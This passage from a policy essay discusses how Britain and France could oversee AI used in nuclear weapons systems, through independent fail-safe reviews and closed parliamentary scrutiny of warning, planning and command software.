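A fail-safe review, which peers discussed in March 2023, is a periodic, independent check of nuclear and related systems. Isabelle Williams argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every country with nuclear weapons needs a new kind of review that takes AI into account.

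Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Williams thinks these assumptions may no longer hold. Like Saltini, she thinks a promise of human control is not enough.

A review could cover the connections between systems as well as the systems themselves. Taking the earlier example, in which software mistook a fuel lorry for a missile launcher, reviewers could feed a false report into an exercise and follow it from the drone to the Prime Minister's briefing. At each stage they would check who could open the original footage and whether anyone did. Separate approvals for the drone software, the map and the summary might never reveal the fault, because each team would have tested only its own part.

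Finding suitable reviewers would be difficult. According to Williams, the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need specialists in both fields, and the AI specialists would need high security clearances. For the review to be independent, the AI specialists should not come from the companies that sold the software.

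A periodic review would miss problems that arose between reviews. A five-year interval might suit a missile, but an AI model could go through dozens of updates in that time. Britain and France could require a smaller review after each important change.

The public would learn less than the government. Ministers could publish when a review took place, what it covered, who led it and how many of its recommendations they had accepted, without describing any weakness. Outsiders would know that a review had happened, but would still have to trust that the reviewers had seen everything and that ministers had fixed the problems the reviewers found.

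### What the two parliaments can learn

Closed parliamentary scrutiny would let people who do not work for the government check the promise. Members with access to secret evidence could ask which software the nuclear forces use, who approved it and how it failed in tests. They could then tell the public whether they were satisfied, even if they could not explain why. Their main weaknesses would be that they lack technical knowledge and depend on officials to tell them what exists.

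In Britain, the Prime Minister, who would order any nuclear strike, regularly answers MPs' questions in the House of Commons. Peers have also pressed the government hard on the subject, but the Lords committee's inquiry and Lord West's questions established only that the government was researching the risks, not whether it was using the software.

French deputies cannot question the President in the same way, because he does not answer to parliament, but they have learned more than British members about the officials and organisations below him. General Burkhard described nuclear planning and Vincenzo Salvetti described warhead simulation at closed hearings. The National Assembly published the transcripts, presumably without the most secret passages.

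There is also little public information about French nuclear AI. Rondepierre's call to build the software in-house does not show what France has already built.

Neither parliament wrote the rules for ordering a nuclear strike. Both vote on defence spending, but they learn little about AI from doing so. A deputy who found a budget for ANUBIS, the planned military network, could not tell from the total how much of the network would run without people.

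Some parliamentarians in both countries see secret intelligence material, through the Intelligence and Security Committee in Britain and the parliamentary delegation for intelligence in France. They oversee intelligence work rather than the nuclear command system as a whole. But they could ask whether software selects or summarises the reports that a Prime Minister or President would read in a nuclear crisis, and whether analysts check what it leaves out.

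The two parliaments would need wider powers, or a new committee with the necessary clearances, to also examine warning systems, strike planning and the transmission of orders. West made a more modest request, to know who is monitoring the work. If ministers named that person, a committee would at least know whom to summon.
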